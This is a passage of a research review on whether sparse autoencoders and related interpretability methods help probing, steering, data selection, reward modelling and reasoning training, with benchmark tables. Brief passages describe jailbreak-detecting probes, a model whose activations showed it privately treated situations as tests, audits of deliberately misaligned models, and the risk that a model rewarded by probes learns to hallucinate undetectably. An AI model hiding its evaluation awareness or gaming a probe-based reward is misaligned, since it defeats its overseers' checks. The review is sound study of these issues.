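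In one of the translated datasets, a single SAE feature detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the sentences into French. The feature was described as "mentions of living rooms" but wasn't active on the French phrase at all, which shows that a short description can make a feature sound more general than it is.

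Anthropic researchers had earlier reported that SAE probes slightly outperformed raw-activation probes on a single dataset. Their SAE probe used each feature's highest strength anywhere in the text, while Kantamneni and colleagues had looked only at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried the Anthropic approach on 60 datasets, SAE probes did better on 19.6% of them, up from 2.2%. They then gave the raw-activation probes a comparable advantage by letting them learn which tokens to attend to, and the SAE probes' share fell to 8.7%. According to *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, Kantamneni and colleagues wanted SAEs to win, but promising results repeatedly disappeared when they looked hard for a strong baseline.

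Newer SAE designs didn't clearly do better. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight published between October 2023 and December 2024 and found a slight upward trend in probing performance that could easily be due to chance.

### Google DeepMind's negative result

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar failure at detecting when a user wants help with something harmful, a task with both commercial and safety uses. The probe had to detect harmful requests even if the user hid them inside a jailbreak, and to recognise harmless requests that contain harmful text, such as an instruction to put a dangerous-sounding sentence into capital letters.

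The team trained probes on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others from different sources, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. They expected the SAE probes to do worse on prompts like those in training and better on unfamiliar ones, for much the same reason that Kantamneni and colleagues had expected SAEs to help with poor data.

Instead, ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect even on the unfamiliar prompts, and the best single SAE feature did worse. Probes using five or more SAE features nearly matched the linear probes on familiar prompts but lost more accuracy on unfamiliar ones. The team wondered whether its SAEs had been trained on too few real conversations, so it trained them further on chat data. This helped, but not enough to match the linear probes.

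The SAEs did help the team discover that its harmful and harmless training prompts differed in formatting, for example in whether they ended in brackets. The team removed these differences before the comparison. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that this slightly favoured the ordinary probes, which might otherwise have learned the formatting. They thought they could probably have found the problem without SAEs, given more time.

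After these results the team cut back its research on improving SAEs. Smith and colleagues said the probing experiment alone would not have justified this decision, but other groups had also found that simpler methods beat SAEs at probing, steering and removing dangerous knowledge. SAEs had beaten good baselines mostly on narrow or contrived tasks. The team reasoned that if SAEs were a large advance, it would be easier to find tasks where they win. It still expected SAEs to be useful for investigating puzzling behaviour, and it did not tell others to stop working on them. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), the team announced a broader move towards practical problems.

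Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, disagreed with part of this reasoning. He argued that even an SAE that broke activations into human concepts perfectly might not produce probes that generalise much better than ordinary ones. The experiment tested the idea that a classifier generalises better when it depends on only a few concepts, which could be false however good the SAE was. He thought the failures should lower people's expectations of interpretability more widely, because using a linear probe only as a classifier doesn't require anyone to understand anything.

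A member of the DeepMind team replied that the shortfall was large enough to imply that the SAEs had failed to find the right concept, though a small one would not have worried him. Another commenter suggested that the model might have its own concept, close to harmful intent but different from the one in the benchmark labels. A feature that captured the model's concept exactly would then score lower than a probe trained on the labels. To test this, the commenter proposed using features to predict what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse, instead of how people would label the prompt.

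The dispute over the cause matters less for the effect on capabilities, because an engineer with labelled examples of a known problem can train a linear probe to detect it in seconds, and an SAE rarely adds anything.

### Steering towards a concept

AxBench, a benchmark Stanford researchers released in January 2025, compares methods for making a model include a given concept in its answers to ordinary instructions. The researchers tested the methods on Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using 500 concepts from published descriptions of SAE features.

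A user can prompt the model to mention a concept, or a developer can fine-tune the model on examples. The "difference of means" method subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it, then adds the resulting direction to the model's activations. With an SAE, the direction comes from the feature whose description matches the concept.

A language model grades each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it includes the concept (*C*), whether it follows the instruction (*I*), and whether it is fluent (*F*). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

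score = 3 / (1/*C* + 1/*I* + 1/*F*)

If someone asks for a pasta recipe and the steering concept is the Golden Gate Bridge, a slightly clumsy recipe that mentions the bridge might get 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, for an overall score of 1.5. An essay about the bridge with no recipe would get 0 for the instruction, which makes the overall score 0. Without this rule, a method could win by steering so hard that the model talks only about the concept.

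In AxBench's steering tests, prompting did best, with an average score of about 0.89, followed by fine-tuning. Difference of means scored about 0.24 and SAEs about 0.17. AxBench also tested concept detection, where difference of means was among the best methods and SAEs were again uncompetitive.

The researchers first chose each SAE feature by its description alone, whereas the other trained methods learned from examples of each concept. When the researchers used the same examples to choose the features, SAEs became much better at detection but no better at steering.

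Some interpretability researchers consider prompting an unfair comparison, since developers spend heavily on training models to follow prompts. This objection is reasonable if AxBench is treated as a test of how well people understand a network. But it matters little for whether SAEs improve capabilities, because a developer can always write a prompt instead.

Steering with SAE features also did worse than steering with raw activations at controlling a model's output language. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a benchmark that tests whether steering can make Llama 3.1 8B answer in a chosen language while staying relevant. Difference of means scored 84.5 on the raw activations and 42.3 on SAE features. The researchers caution that the two versions used different layers of the model, so the SAE may not be responsible for the whole gap.

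### Choosing better features

Part of the problem with SAE steering is that people choose features by what activates them rather than by how they affect the model's output. A feature might be active on every mention of cake without making the model any more likely to write about cake. Arad and colleagues reported in 2025 that choosing features by their effect on the output improved SAE steering scores by a factor of two to three.

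Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, used a different rule to choose features for steering. They turned up one feature at a time, measured how much the probabilities of the model's most likely next tokens changed, and took the features that changed them most as candidates. Across three models, this raised steering scores by an average of 52.5% over the method from Arad and colleagues.

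These improvements are large, but the 52.5% figure compares two ways of choosing SAE features. It isn't evidence that SAEs now steer better than a prompt.

Choosing features by hand is also harder than it looks. For a 2026 post on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability team collected ten groups of three to five features with similar descriptions, in which only one feature steered the answer to a particular prompt. In one group, for the question "What is the color of a sapphire?", three features looked as if they might represent blue, but the passages that most activated one of them had no special connection with blue.

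It may be wrong to give any direction a single meaning. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained one steering vector that produces four different behaviours at different strengths. He also trained two vectors that each steer towards their own task but, added together, steer towards an unrelated one. He trained the vectors to have these properties, so ordinary SAE features may be much more consistent. Still, the result means that a feature's effect at one strength does not guarantee its effect at another, so a product that relies on steering would need testing at every strength it uses.

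### Do more interpretable features steer better?

Wang and colleagues also tested whether a better understanding of a model gives better control of it, a hope behind much interpretability research. They trained 90 SAEs, one for each combination of three models, five designs and six levels of sparsity, and gave each two scores.

The interpretability score measured how well a language model could predict a feature's activity from a written description, much as in Cunningham and colleagues' test. The steering score followed AxBench's method, with 100 features from each SAE. The researchers then compared the SAEs in pairs and checked whether the more interpretable SAE was also better for steering. They summarised the result with Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pairs where the more interpretable SAE was better for steering minus the share where it was worse, with a correction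 for ties.

Kendall's correlation between an SAE's interpretability and how well it steered was 0.30. The more interpretable SAE steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% if the scores were unrelated. Kendall's correlation is usually smaller than the Spearman correlation, which Ren and colleagues used for safety benchmarks. Here, 0.30 corresponds roughly to a Spearman correlation of 0.43. The relationship between interpretability and steering also varied with the number of features active per token.

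| SAEs compared | Kendall's correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 90 | 0.30 | 0.16 to 0.42 |
| About 50 active features | 0.54 | 0.16 to 0.87 |
| About 160 active features | 0.18 | −0.25 to 0.55 |
| About 520 active features | −0.22 | −0.59 to 0.16 |
| About 820 active features | −0.05 | −0.44 to 0.38 |

Each of the lower four rows compares only 15 SAEs, so the intervals are wide. The link is clear only for the sparsest SAEs.

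When Wang and colleagues kept only the features their selection rule picked, the correlation between interpretability and steering performance dropped to about zero. They take this as evidence that interpretability is irrelevant, or even harmful, for the most effective steering features. But part of the drop may occur because picking the best features from every SAE probably makes the SAEs more alike in how well they steer, which leaves less variation for interpretability to explain.

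The result counts against a simple version of the shared-knowledge argument, in which any improvement in understanding leads to a similar improvement in performance. An engineer who made SAE features easier to describe could not count on getting better control of the model. But the study defines interpretability narrowly, as whether a description predicts when a feature is active, and steering depends on what the feature does once it is active. Someone who understood how later layers use a feature might well steer better. The study also tested whether a model could be made to talk about a concept, which is very different from making it reason better.

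### Plain neurons as a rival

The original argument for SAEs was that single neurons are hard to interpret, but some researchers now doubt that they are so hard to interpret. If they are right, the model's own neurons are an alternative to SAEs that requires no extra training.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used an AI agent or a simple text search to choose neurons in open models, based on what activated the neurons and what they contributed to the model's output. The work was part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with the neurons worked about as well as steering with trained methods. The neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours hidden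 in fine-tuned models.

These neurons seem to work because their effects are simpler than their causes. The companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John. The two subjects are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to output "John". In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

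Goodfire reached a similar conclusion with a larger model. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert layers of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B at each step, and the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents describe neurons. Using these descriptions, a judge model was 95% accurate at telling passages that activated a neuron from random text. This test is fairly easy, because even a rough description of a neuron for legal contracts is enough to tell a contract from a recipe. In a harder test, simulating a neuron's activity token by token reversed 73% of the reversible damage caused by removing the neuron.

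The neuron results weaken the case for SAEs but not for interpretability, because choosing a neuron by its contribution to the output requires some understanding of what that neuron does. If steering with neurons works as well as steering with trained tools, the shared-knowledge argument could still be right about interpretability even if SAEs were the wrong tool.

### How reliable are the scores?

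Researchers usually compare SAEs on SAEBench, a standard collection of tests. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) checked six of these tests by running each one five times on the same SAE with different random seeds, so any change in the score had to be noise. He used this noise to calculate how far apart two SAEs' scores must be for a single run of each to show a real difference.

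| Test | What it measures | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing on 113 datasets | Detecting labelled concepts with five features | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretability | Predicting a feature's activity from its description | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Spurious correlation removal | Removing a deliberate bias from a probe by switching off 10 features | 0.174 | 0.031 |
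| Targeted probe perturbation | Damaging one probe but not similar ones by switching off 50 features | 0.094 | 0.083 |

In the last row, the smallest reliable difference is nearly as large as the score itself.

The last two tests had a worse fault. In some settings, SAEs scored lower the longer Chanin trained them, which would mean that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. He also made artificial activations from 16,384 known features, so he could check how many of them an SAE had found. When spurious correlation removal switched off many features at once, SAEs that had found more of the known features tended to score lower.

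Even the better tests did not reliably distinguish between similar SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of one design, three times each from different random starting points. On several tests, a different variant scored best in each of the three rounds. A researcher who ran such a test once could therefore publish a result as an improvement when the difference came from the random starting point.

The probing test, adapted from the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues, was the least noisy of those available, which makes their negative result more credible. Random error in either of two scores weakens the correlation between them, so the true link between interpretability and steering may be somewhat stronger than the 0.30 found by Wang and colleagues.

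Other researchers have compared SAE scores with random baselines. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on transformers with random weights, and in several settings these SAEs got interpretability scores similar to those of SAEs trained on trained models. Some apparent concepts may therefore come from patterns in the text itself. For example, a feature that responds to the word "Tuesday" can exist in an untrained network because the word always enters as the same tokens. Korznikov and colleagues (2026) left parts of the SAE at random values and found that these partly random SAEs came close to fully trained ones on several common measures. Both results mean that a high interpretability score is weak evidence by itself that an SAE has found something real, though neither proves that trained SAEs fail to do so.

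In their survey, Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude that studies disagree about whether SAEs are useful largely because they test them on different tasks and against different baselines. For instance, information about which language a text is in helps a model write in French but interferes with matching documents across languages in a search engine, and removing it with an SAE has improved such searches. In text classification, one group found that SAE features outperformed ordinary probes on the last token, while Kantamneni and colleagues found that most of the advantage disappeared when they used stronger probes. Lamsiyah and colleagues don't attribute the whole disagreement to weak baselines, because the studies also used different data, features and classifiers.

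### Discovering what nobody has labelled

The detection and steering tests all start from a concept somebody has already named. Defenders of SAEs, including Peng and colleagues in 2025, reply that a supervised method will naturally do better at finding what its labels describe, and that SAEs are for finding concepts nobody thought to label.

Some of the evidence comes from the negative studies themselves. One dataset Kantamneni and colleagues used, CoLA, labels sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. One SAE feature seemed to be active on ungrammatical text but often disagreed with the labels. When they read the sentences in question, they found that the labels were often wrong. They asked three language models to judge 1,000 CoLA sentences, and the majority disagreed with the label on 25% of them. An earlier check by people had found 13% disagreement, so the models may have been too strict,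 but the dataset clearly contains errors.

The researchers later found that plain logistic regression could reveal the same errors. Similarly, in the dataset of human and ChatGPT writing, an SAE feature for punctuation led them to notice that the ChatGPT passages were more likely to end in a full stop. They then showed that an ordinary probe was also most active on punctuation.

Kantamneni and colleagues count both cases as draws. I think this slightly undervalues SAEs, because in both cases the SAE found the error first, and it is easier to find an error with a simple method once you know it's there. The single grammar feature also did considerably better than logistic regression on the mislabelled sentences. This makes sense, since the logistic regression learned from the wrong labels, while the SAE learned its feature without any labels.

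Finding bad labels is also one of the more plausible ways for SAEs to improve capabilities, because removing errors from a training set may produce a better model. But neither study retrained a language model on the cleaned data, so neither measured any gain.

Marks thinks discovery accounts for only about 35% of interpretability's expected value. He sees more value in cases where people know what is wrong but can't collect data that isolates it. His example is a classifier that guesses people's professions from their biographies and relies partly on gender. A person can read descriptions of the classifier's SAE features and switch off the features about gender, even without examples that separate gender from profession. But Marks acknowledges that deleting gendered words from the biographies also works well, so this task was easier than it had seemed. A critic in the same discussion doubted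 that such cases would come up often in practice, because people who put as much effort into creating data as into interpretability could usually get the examples they need.

Simpler methods now compete with SAEs in discovery too. Marks notes that searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative to SAEs in an exercise where teams had to find a model's hidden objective. A DeepMind researcher compared SAEs to clustering, a standard way of sorting data into groups, and thought it unclear whether SAEs lead to better hypotheses than methods that need no expensive training or access to a model's internals.

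In May 2026, Anthropic published *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), which introduces a method that trains one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Like an SAE, the method needs no labels. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers used it to find cases where the model's activations indicated that it was treating a situation as a test, although it had not written this. On a benchmark where AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents using the method did better than the baselines. Marks is also one of the method's inventors.

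In a good test of discovery, researchers would hide several faults in a model or its training data and give teams the same time and budget to find them. Some teams would use SAEs, and others would use neurons, text search or verbal descriptions. The teams should not know what kind of fault to look for. The budget would have to cover the cost of training each tool, which would put SAEs at a large disadvantage in a single investigation but a much smaller one if hundreds of investigations could share the same SAE.

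## Experiments that use internal features to raise task scores

Using a feature to detect a concept, or to make a model mention one, doesn't make the model better at mathematics or coding. Some researchers have therefore used features in training, where a gain should show up in ordinary test scores. The most thoroughly documented attempt is *Teach the Way It Thinks* (Jing, Dai and colleagues, 2026). Its method, SAERL, uses SAEs to decide which maths problems a model practises on and in what order. The team, at Tsinghua University, wanted higher scores from less training and doesn't present the work as safety research. People who worry that safety research speeds up capabilities have this kind of case in mind, where capability researchers use a tool that safety researchers did much to develop.

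### How SAERL chooses and orders problems

In this kind of reinforcement learning, the model attempts each problem several times and a program marks the answers. Jing and colleagues mainly used GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1. It scores each attempt by subtracting the average reward for that problem from the attempt's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation. If two of eight attempts are right, each right one scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every attempt scores zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Training therefore uses a lot of compute on problems that are too easy or too hard, and choosing problems well could save much of it.

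The researchers had a model with 1.5 billion parameters answer each of 103,022 problems from a public set eight times. For every token of an answer, they calculated the direction in which training would push the activation at one layer and measured how much of that push lay along each SAE feature. This gave them a list of 256 numbers for each problem, describing what training on it would change in the model.

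SAERL goes through the problems from the strongest push to the weakest and keeps a problem only if its list differs enough from the list of every problem already kept. With just two features, for example, three problems might have the lists (4, 3), (2, 1.5) and (0, 2). The second points in the same direction as the first but is weaker, so SAERL drops it. The third has a similarity of 0.6 to the first and would stay if the limit were 0.9. This procedure would lose the problems that the small model failed all eight times, because they produce no push. The researchers put them back because a model should eventually learn to solve them. That left 44,510 problems, or 43% of the original set.

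To arrange these problems, the researchers recorded which features of a second SAE were active on each problem and its written solution, then sorted the problems into ten groups with similar activity. These groups differ from the dataset's own topic labels. One is mostly limits and sequences, while another mixes short, easy algebra from many topics. A simple regression, trained on 3,000 problems with difficulty labels, estimated how hard the rest were. The researchers then ordered each group from easy to hard and drew each batch of 128 problems from a single group, except that they swapped the last eight problems for eight from another group's batch. Swapping eight worked better than swapping 0, 4, 16 or 32.

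### What SAERL gained

The next table compares SAERL with ordinary GRPO on all the problems and with the best of the other methods the researchers tried, for two sizes of Qwen2.5-Math. Accuracy is the average over six maths tests after 900 training steps. The target for each test is the lowest final score that any of the compared methods reached.

| | Ordinary GRPO | Best other method | SAERL |
|---|---|---|---|
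| Accuracy, 1.5B | 49.5% | 50.6% | 52.6% |
| Steps to target, 1.5B | 537 | 463 | 310 |
| Accuracy, 7B | 60.0% | 61.4% | 61.9% |
| Steps to target, 7B | 313 | 250 | 223 |

SAERL needed 42% fewer training steps than ordinary GRPO on the smaller model and 29% fewer on the larger one. Both SAEs came from models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, so the larger model did better with a curriculum built using SAEs from small models.

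The best competitor on the smaller model sorted the problems by the dataset's difficulty labels. On the larger model, it was GAINRL, which schedules problems by the angles between a model's raw activations. SAERL beat GAINRL by half a point.

A good part of the gain comes from one small test, AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. The researchers counted a problem as solved if any of eight attempts was right. At both model sizes, SAERL solved two more problems than ordinary GRPO, which adds 1.1 points to the six-test average. Without AIME, the gain falls from 3.1 points to 2.4 on the smaller model and from 1.9 to 0.9 on the larger one. When Jing and colleagues scored AIME by average accuracy instead, in an appendix, the smaller model's gain was 2.2 points and the reduction in steps was 30%.

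The researchers trained the smaller model three times with each method. A chart shows the spread on the five other tests, but the tables don't give one. In the main results, which count a problem as solved if any attempt was right, every AIME score is a whole number of thirtieths. An average of three runs would rarely be one, so the headline figures probably come from single runs. That means the half-point difference on the larger model can't be distinguished from luck. Luck is less likely to explain the whole effect on the smaller model, because SAERL also raised its average by 1.4 points with a different training algorithm and by 1.9 points with batches four times as large.

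### Do the features matter?

Jing and colleagues also tested parts of the method separately and replaced the SAE features with raw activations or gradients. These results are for the smaller model. The step counts differ from those above because the target depends on which methods are compared.

| Method | Accuracy | Steps to target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 49.5% | 600 |
| Selection only | 52.4% | 427 |
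| Selection only, with raw gradients | 50.8% | – |
| Ordering and batching only | 52.5% | 437 |
| Ordering and batching only, with raw activations | 50.3% | – |
| Ordering only | 50.9% | 610 |
| Batching only | 49.8% | 590 |
| Everything | 52.6% | 333 |

The most important comparison is with raw activations, which the SAE versions beat by 1.6 and 2.2 points, or by 1.9 and 1.3 points without AIME. SAEs usually lost when researchers compared them with ordinary probes. A likely reason for the difference is that a probe learns from labels which directions matter, but nobody has labels for what a maths problem would teach a model. SAERL instead needs a good measure of similarity between problems, and splitting activations into features may provide one. The gain depends on the choice of SAE, though. With one from Llama 3.1 8B, ordering and batching reached only 50.4%, about the same as with raw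 activations.

Some of the other results are harder to explain. Ordering alone and batching alone saved almost no steps, yet together they raised accuracy by three points and saved 163 steps. Adding selection saved about 100 more steps but raised accuracy by only 0.1 points. The parts may depend on each other, or some of the pattern may be noise.

SAERL's description of each problem also includes 26 measurements that don't come from an SAE, such as the problem's length and share of digits. These probably contributed little, since 97 of the 100 most useful inputs to a separate model that predicted difficulty were SAE features. The difficulty labels, which also don't come from an SAE, matter more. When the regression learned from another dataset's labels, accuracy with ordering and batching fell from 52.5% to 50.9%, close to the result of sorting by labels without an SAE.

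Repetition could also explain part of the benefit of selection. In 900 steps, a model goes through the full set of problems 1.1 times but through the selected ones 2.6 times. Training on a random 43% of the problems would show how much this matters, but the comparison has no such baseline. Repetition can't be the whole explanation, because ordering and batching helped about as much without removing any problems.

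Training takes fewer steps, but this doesn't yet save money. Selection took 32.6 GPU-hours, compared with 61.7 and 277.4 for two competing gradient-based methods, but that figure excludes the 468 GPU-hours spent training the two SAEs. Anyone who needed new SAEs for one small training run would have to save that much elsewhere to break even. Public SAEs for Qwen models have since appeared, and a company that trained many models could spread the cost across them.

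### IRDS and other ways of choosing data

Before SAERL, other researchers had used features to choose training data. In 2025, Xianjun Yang and colleagues used SAE features to pick a varied set of examples for instruction tuning, and Da Ma and colleagues used a related method to pick examples suited to a particular task. Neither method could account for which examples the model was getting wrong, because instruction data rarely has a single right answer.

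Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *IRDS*, added that information. Their method groups SAE features into 256 clusters, which correspond roughly to kinds of problem, such as geometry or counting divisors. The model attempts each problem eight times, and its number of successes *s* determines two weights:

difficulty = 1/(*s* + 1) + 1/(*s* + 2) + … + 1/9

trainability = (*s* + 1)(9 − *s*) / 110

| Successes out of eight | Difficulty | Trainability |
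|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.83 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.23 |
| 8 | 0.11 | 0.08 |

IRDS looks for kinds of problem that are harder for the model than their trainability would suggest, then favours trainable problems of those kinds. It adds problems one at a time and gives less credit for a weakness it has already covered. In a simple case, the first problem of a new kind might add log 2 (0.69) to the total and the second only log 1.5 (0.41), so a problem of a different kind would be the better choice.

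The researchers trained three models on 20% of a maths dataset, with each data-selection method choosing its own 20%. IRDS scored 67.0% on Qwen3-4B and 54.2% on Qwen3-1.7B, about four points above the best competing method on both. On Llama 3.1 8B it scored 22.6%, half a point above random selection. Each figure comes from a single training run.

When Li and colleagues replaced the SAE clusters with compressed gradients of the same size, scores fell by 4.5, 2.1 and 1.1 points. This eliminated IRDS's lead on the 4B model and on Llama but left about half of it on the 1.7B model. Removing the trainability weight lowered scores far more, by up to 19.1 points, because the method then filled its budget with problems the model always failed. So the part of IRDS that raises scores most is a count of right answers, which requires no interpretability.

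Jing and colleagues tested IRDS as a competing method, and it scored 50.1%, only 0.6 points above ordinary GRPO. Ordinary GRPO trained on the whole dataset, which makes this a harder comparison than the main ones in *IRDS*, which are between subsets of equal size. The model and the problems were also different, and researchers have less reason to tune a competing method well. Still, a gain of four points over other selection methods is a poor guide to the gain over using all the data.

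### Features as a source of reward

Features can also help to score a model's answers. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a reward model called SARM from the first half of a Llama 3 model. An SAE converts the activation at the last token of an answer into feature strengths, and the reward is their weighted sum:

reward = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*z*ₙ

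Here *z*ᵢ is the strength of feature *i*, and training on human preferences sets its weight *w*ᵢ. Anyone can look up which features raised or lowered a score. When the researchers increased the weight of a safety feature by hand, rewards for safe answers to dangerous questions rose and other rewards barely changed. The descriptions of features may not be fully accurate. GPT-4o described one feature as "ethical considerations", but the feature was also active on a polite invitation to ask further questions.

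The version of SARM made from an 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, which tests whether a reward model prefers the best of several answers. The strongest ordinary reward model of similar size scored 71.8. It came from the Skywork team, whose preference data SARM also used. The best larger one, with 27 billion parameters, scored 72.5. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the SAE with a random layer of the same size, SARM's score fell to 68.4, so the SAE's features contributed more than extra parameters alone would.

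About 1.3 points of the 1.8-point gap between SARM and the Skywork model come from one of the benchmark's six parts, which covers questions with several equally good answers. SARM did slightly worse on factual accuracy and safety. The same half of Llama with an ordinary scoring layer and no SAE would have been a more informative baseline. A high score on this benchmark also doesn't mean that a language model trained with SARM would give better answers.

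In Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* (2026), probes check a language model's activations for signs that it is making something up, and reinforcement learning rewards the model for avoiding or correcting such statements. This takes much less compute than using another model to check every claim, and the researchers report fewer hallucinations. The features come from probes, so the result isn't evidence for SAEs. The improvement is mainly in reliability, and the model might learn to make things up in ways the probe doesn't detect, which is a risk with any feature used as a reward.

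In September 2026, Ai2, a non-profit institute that publishes the data and intermediate versions of its Olmo models, described another Goodfire project. Preference training had made Olmo 3 more capable in general, but also more likely to answer harmful requests presented as fiction or hypothetical questions. Goodfire traced part of the problem to individual training examples that ranked a compliant answer above a refusal, then tested changes meant to restore the refusals without losing the other gains.

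The same method, which searches without predefined labels, found a change that nobody would have thought to test for. Training had made Olmo more willing to write fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the fish. Ai2's account does not describe any improvement in general ability from this discovery. The benefit for capabilities would be indirect, because a developer who can repair side effects has less reason to give up a training method that works.

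### Reasoning training for a dollar

*Resa* (Wang, Asilis and colleagues, 2025) reports that an SAE can give a small model nearly all the benefit of reinforcement learning for about $1 and 20 minutes of training, cutting the cost by a factor of more than 2,000.

Their procedure is close to the one that Chen, Engels and Tegmark used to fit a model to its SAE. The researchers train an SAE on a model's activations while the model reads maths questions and their final answers, and fine-tune the model around it in the same way. Then they remove the SAE and keep the fine-tuning. Averages over six tests of maths and science, for a model with 1.5 billion parameters distilled from DeepSeek-R1, were as follows:

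| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 41.2% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on questions and final answers | 39.0% |
| With an SAE | 47.3% |
| Reinforcement learning | 48.2% |

This result is puzzling because the training goal is only to imitate the original model, and Chen and colleagues saw little change in general knowledge after they removed their SAE. Ordinary fine-tuning is a weak baseline because it teaches a reasoning model to give answers without reasoning steps. The model before fine-tuning is a better baseline, and the same method with a random SAE in place of the trained one would be better still.

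Wang and colleagues also raised their headline scores by testing several checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) and reporting the best. In a second experiment on a larger dataset, ten checkpoints scored between 40.9% and 49.0%, and the paper reports the highest. Their average was 44.6%, which would reduce the gain over the untrained model from 7.8 points to 3.4. The scores for the reinforcement-learning models also came from their best checkpoints, so that comparison is fairer. But two of the six tests are AIME exams with 30 problems and one attempt at each, and on tests this small the best of ten checkpoints scores highest partly by luck.

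There is also little sign that "reasoning features" were responsible. Wang and colleagues counted the features at each layer that were active only on the markers around the model's reasoning, then repeated the training at 26 different layers. The layer that gave the best model had none of these features. Across all 26 layers, the correlation between the number of features and the final score is about −0.2. They acknowledge that the count for a single layer predicts little, but argue that scores and features cluster in similar parts of the network. This clustering is weak evidence because the scores are so noisy.

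### Steering for truth and for reasoning

*Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) reported the best-known early gain from steering, without using an SAE. Kenneth Li, Patel and colleagues trained probes to tell true answers from false ones using the output of individual attention heads. They chose the heads where the probes worked best and pushed their output in the "true" direction while the model wrote. This raised the truthfulness score of Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, from 32.5% to 65.1% on TruthfulQA.

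The model had learned no new facts, so the gain came from making better use of what it already represented. Stronger steering made answers less helpful. On plain LLaMA, a prompt with a few worked examples did better than the intervention alone, and combining the two did best. So a good prompt was already hard for steering to beat in 2023, and AxBench later found the same for SAEs.

In 2025, Galichin and colleagues tried to improve the reasoning of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 by steering it with an SAE. They looked for features that are active around the words reasoning models use when they hesitate or check their work. Turning up these features raised scores on reasoning tests by about 2.2% and made the model's reasoning about 20.5% longer. Longer reasoning often improves accuracy by itself, so a fair baseline would be the same model made to reason for equally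 long by a simpler method, such as adding the word "wait" whenever it would otherwise stop.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested whether features of this kind represent reasoning. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 features whose activity differed most between text with reasoning and text without it. For each feature, they then inserted a few of the words that activate it most strongly into text that contained no reasoning. This activated between 45% and 90% of the features, depending on the combination.

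For features that passed this test, a language model wrote counterexamples: passages without reasoning that activated the feature, and paraphrases of real reasoning that didn't. No feature passed both tests.

Ma and colleagues suggest that the sparsity penalty is part of the cause. Suppose an activation during reasoning has a strength of 1 in the direction for "wait" and a strength of 0.1 in each of 100 other directions, which vary with the problem and the phrasing. Together, the other directions contribute as much to the activation's squared length as "wait" does. But with the penalty λ set to 0.4, the best sparse description lowers each strength by 0.2 and sets any strength below 0.2 to zero, so it keeps "wait" at 0.8 and drops the other 100.

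Ma and colleagues define a reasoning feature strictly, requiring it to stay active however the text is reworded. A feature that only detects "wait" would fail that test but could still be useful if turning it up made the model stop and check its work. Ma and colleagues also tried steering on a small scale and found minimal changes in their benchmark results. This makes a large general effect unlikely, although they didn't exactly repeat the experiment by Galichin and colleagues.

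### The results side by side

The table compares each result with a baseline that used no SAE. The baseline for the reward model is the best ordinary reward model of similar size, and the baseline for Resa is the reinforcement-learning model that the researchers set out to match. None of the models in the table has more than 10 billion parameters.

| Study and model | Baseline without an SAE | Gain over it | Spread | Clear win? |
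|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jing and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | Problems sorted by difficulty label | +2.0 points | Three runs, on a chart only | Yes |
| The same, 7B | Schedule based on raw activations | +0.5 points | Not given | Too close to call |
| Li and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | LIMR, another selection method | +3.9 points | One run | Yes |
| The same, Qwen3-1.7B | LIMR | +4.0 points | One run | Yes |
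| The same, Llama 3.1 8B | Random selection | +0.5 points | One run | Too close to call |
| Zhang and colleagues, half of Llama 3 8B | Skywork reward model | +1.8 points | Not given | Yes, on one benchmark |
| Wang and colleagues, distilled Qwen 1.5B | Reinforcement learning | −0.9 and +0.6 points on two datasets | Up to 8 points between checkpoints | No, but much cheaper |
| Galichin and colleagues, distilled Llama 8B | Same model without steering | About +2.2% | – | No strong competitor |
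| Kenneth Li and colleagues, Alpaca 7B (no SAE) | Same model without steering | +32.6 points | – | Not a test of SAEs |

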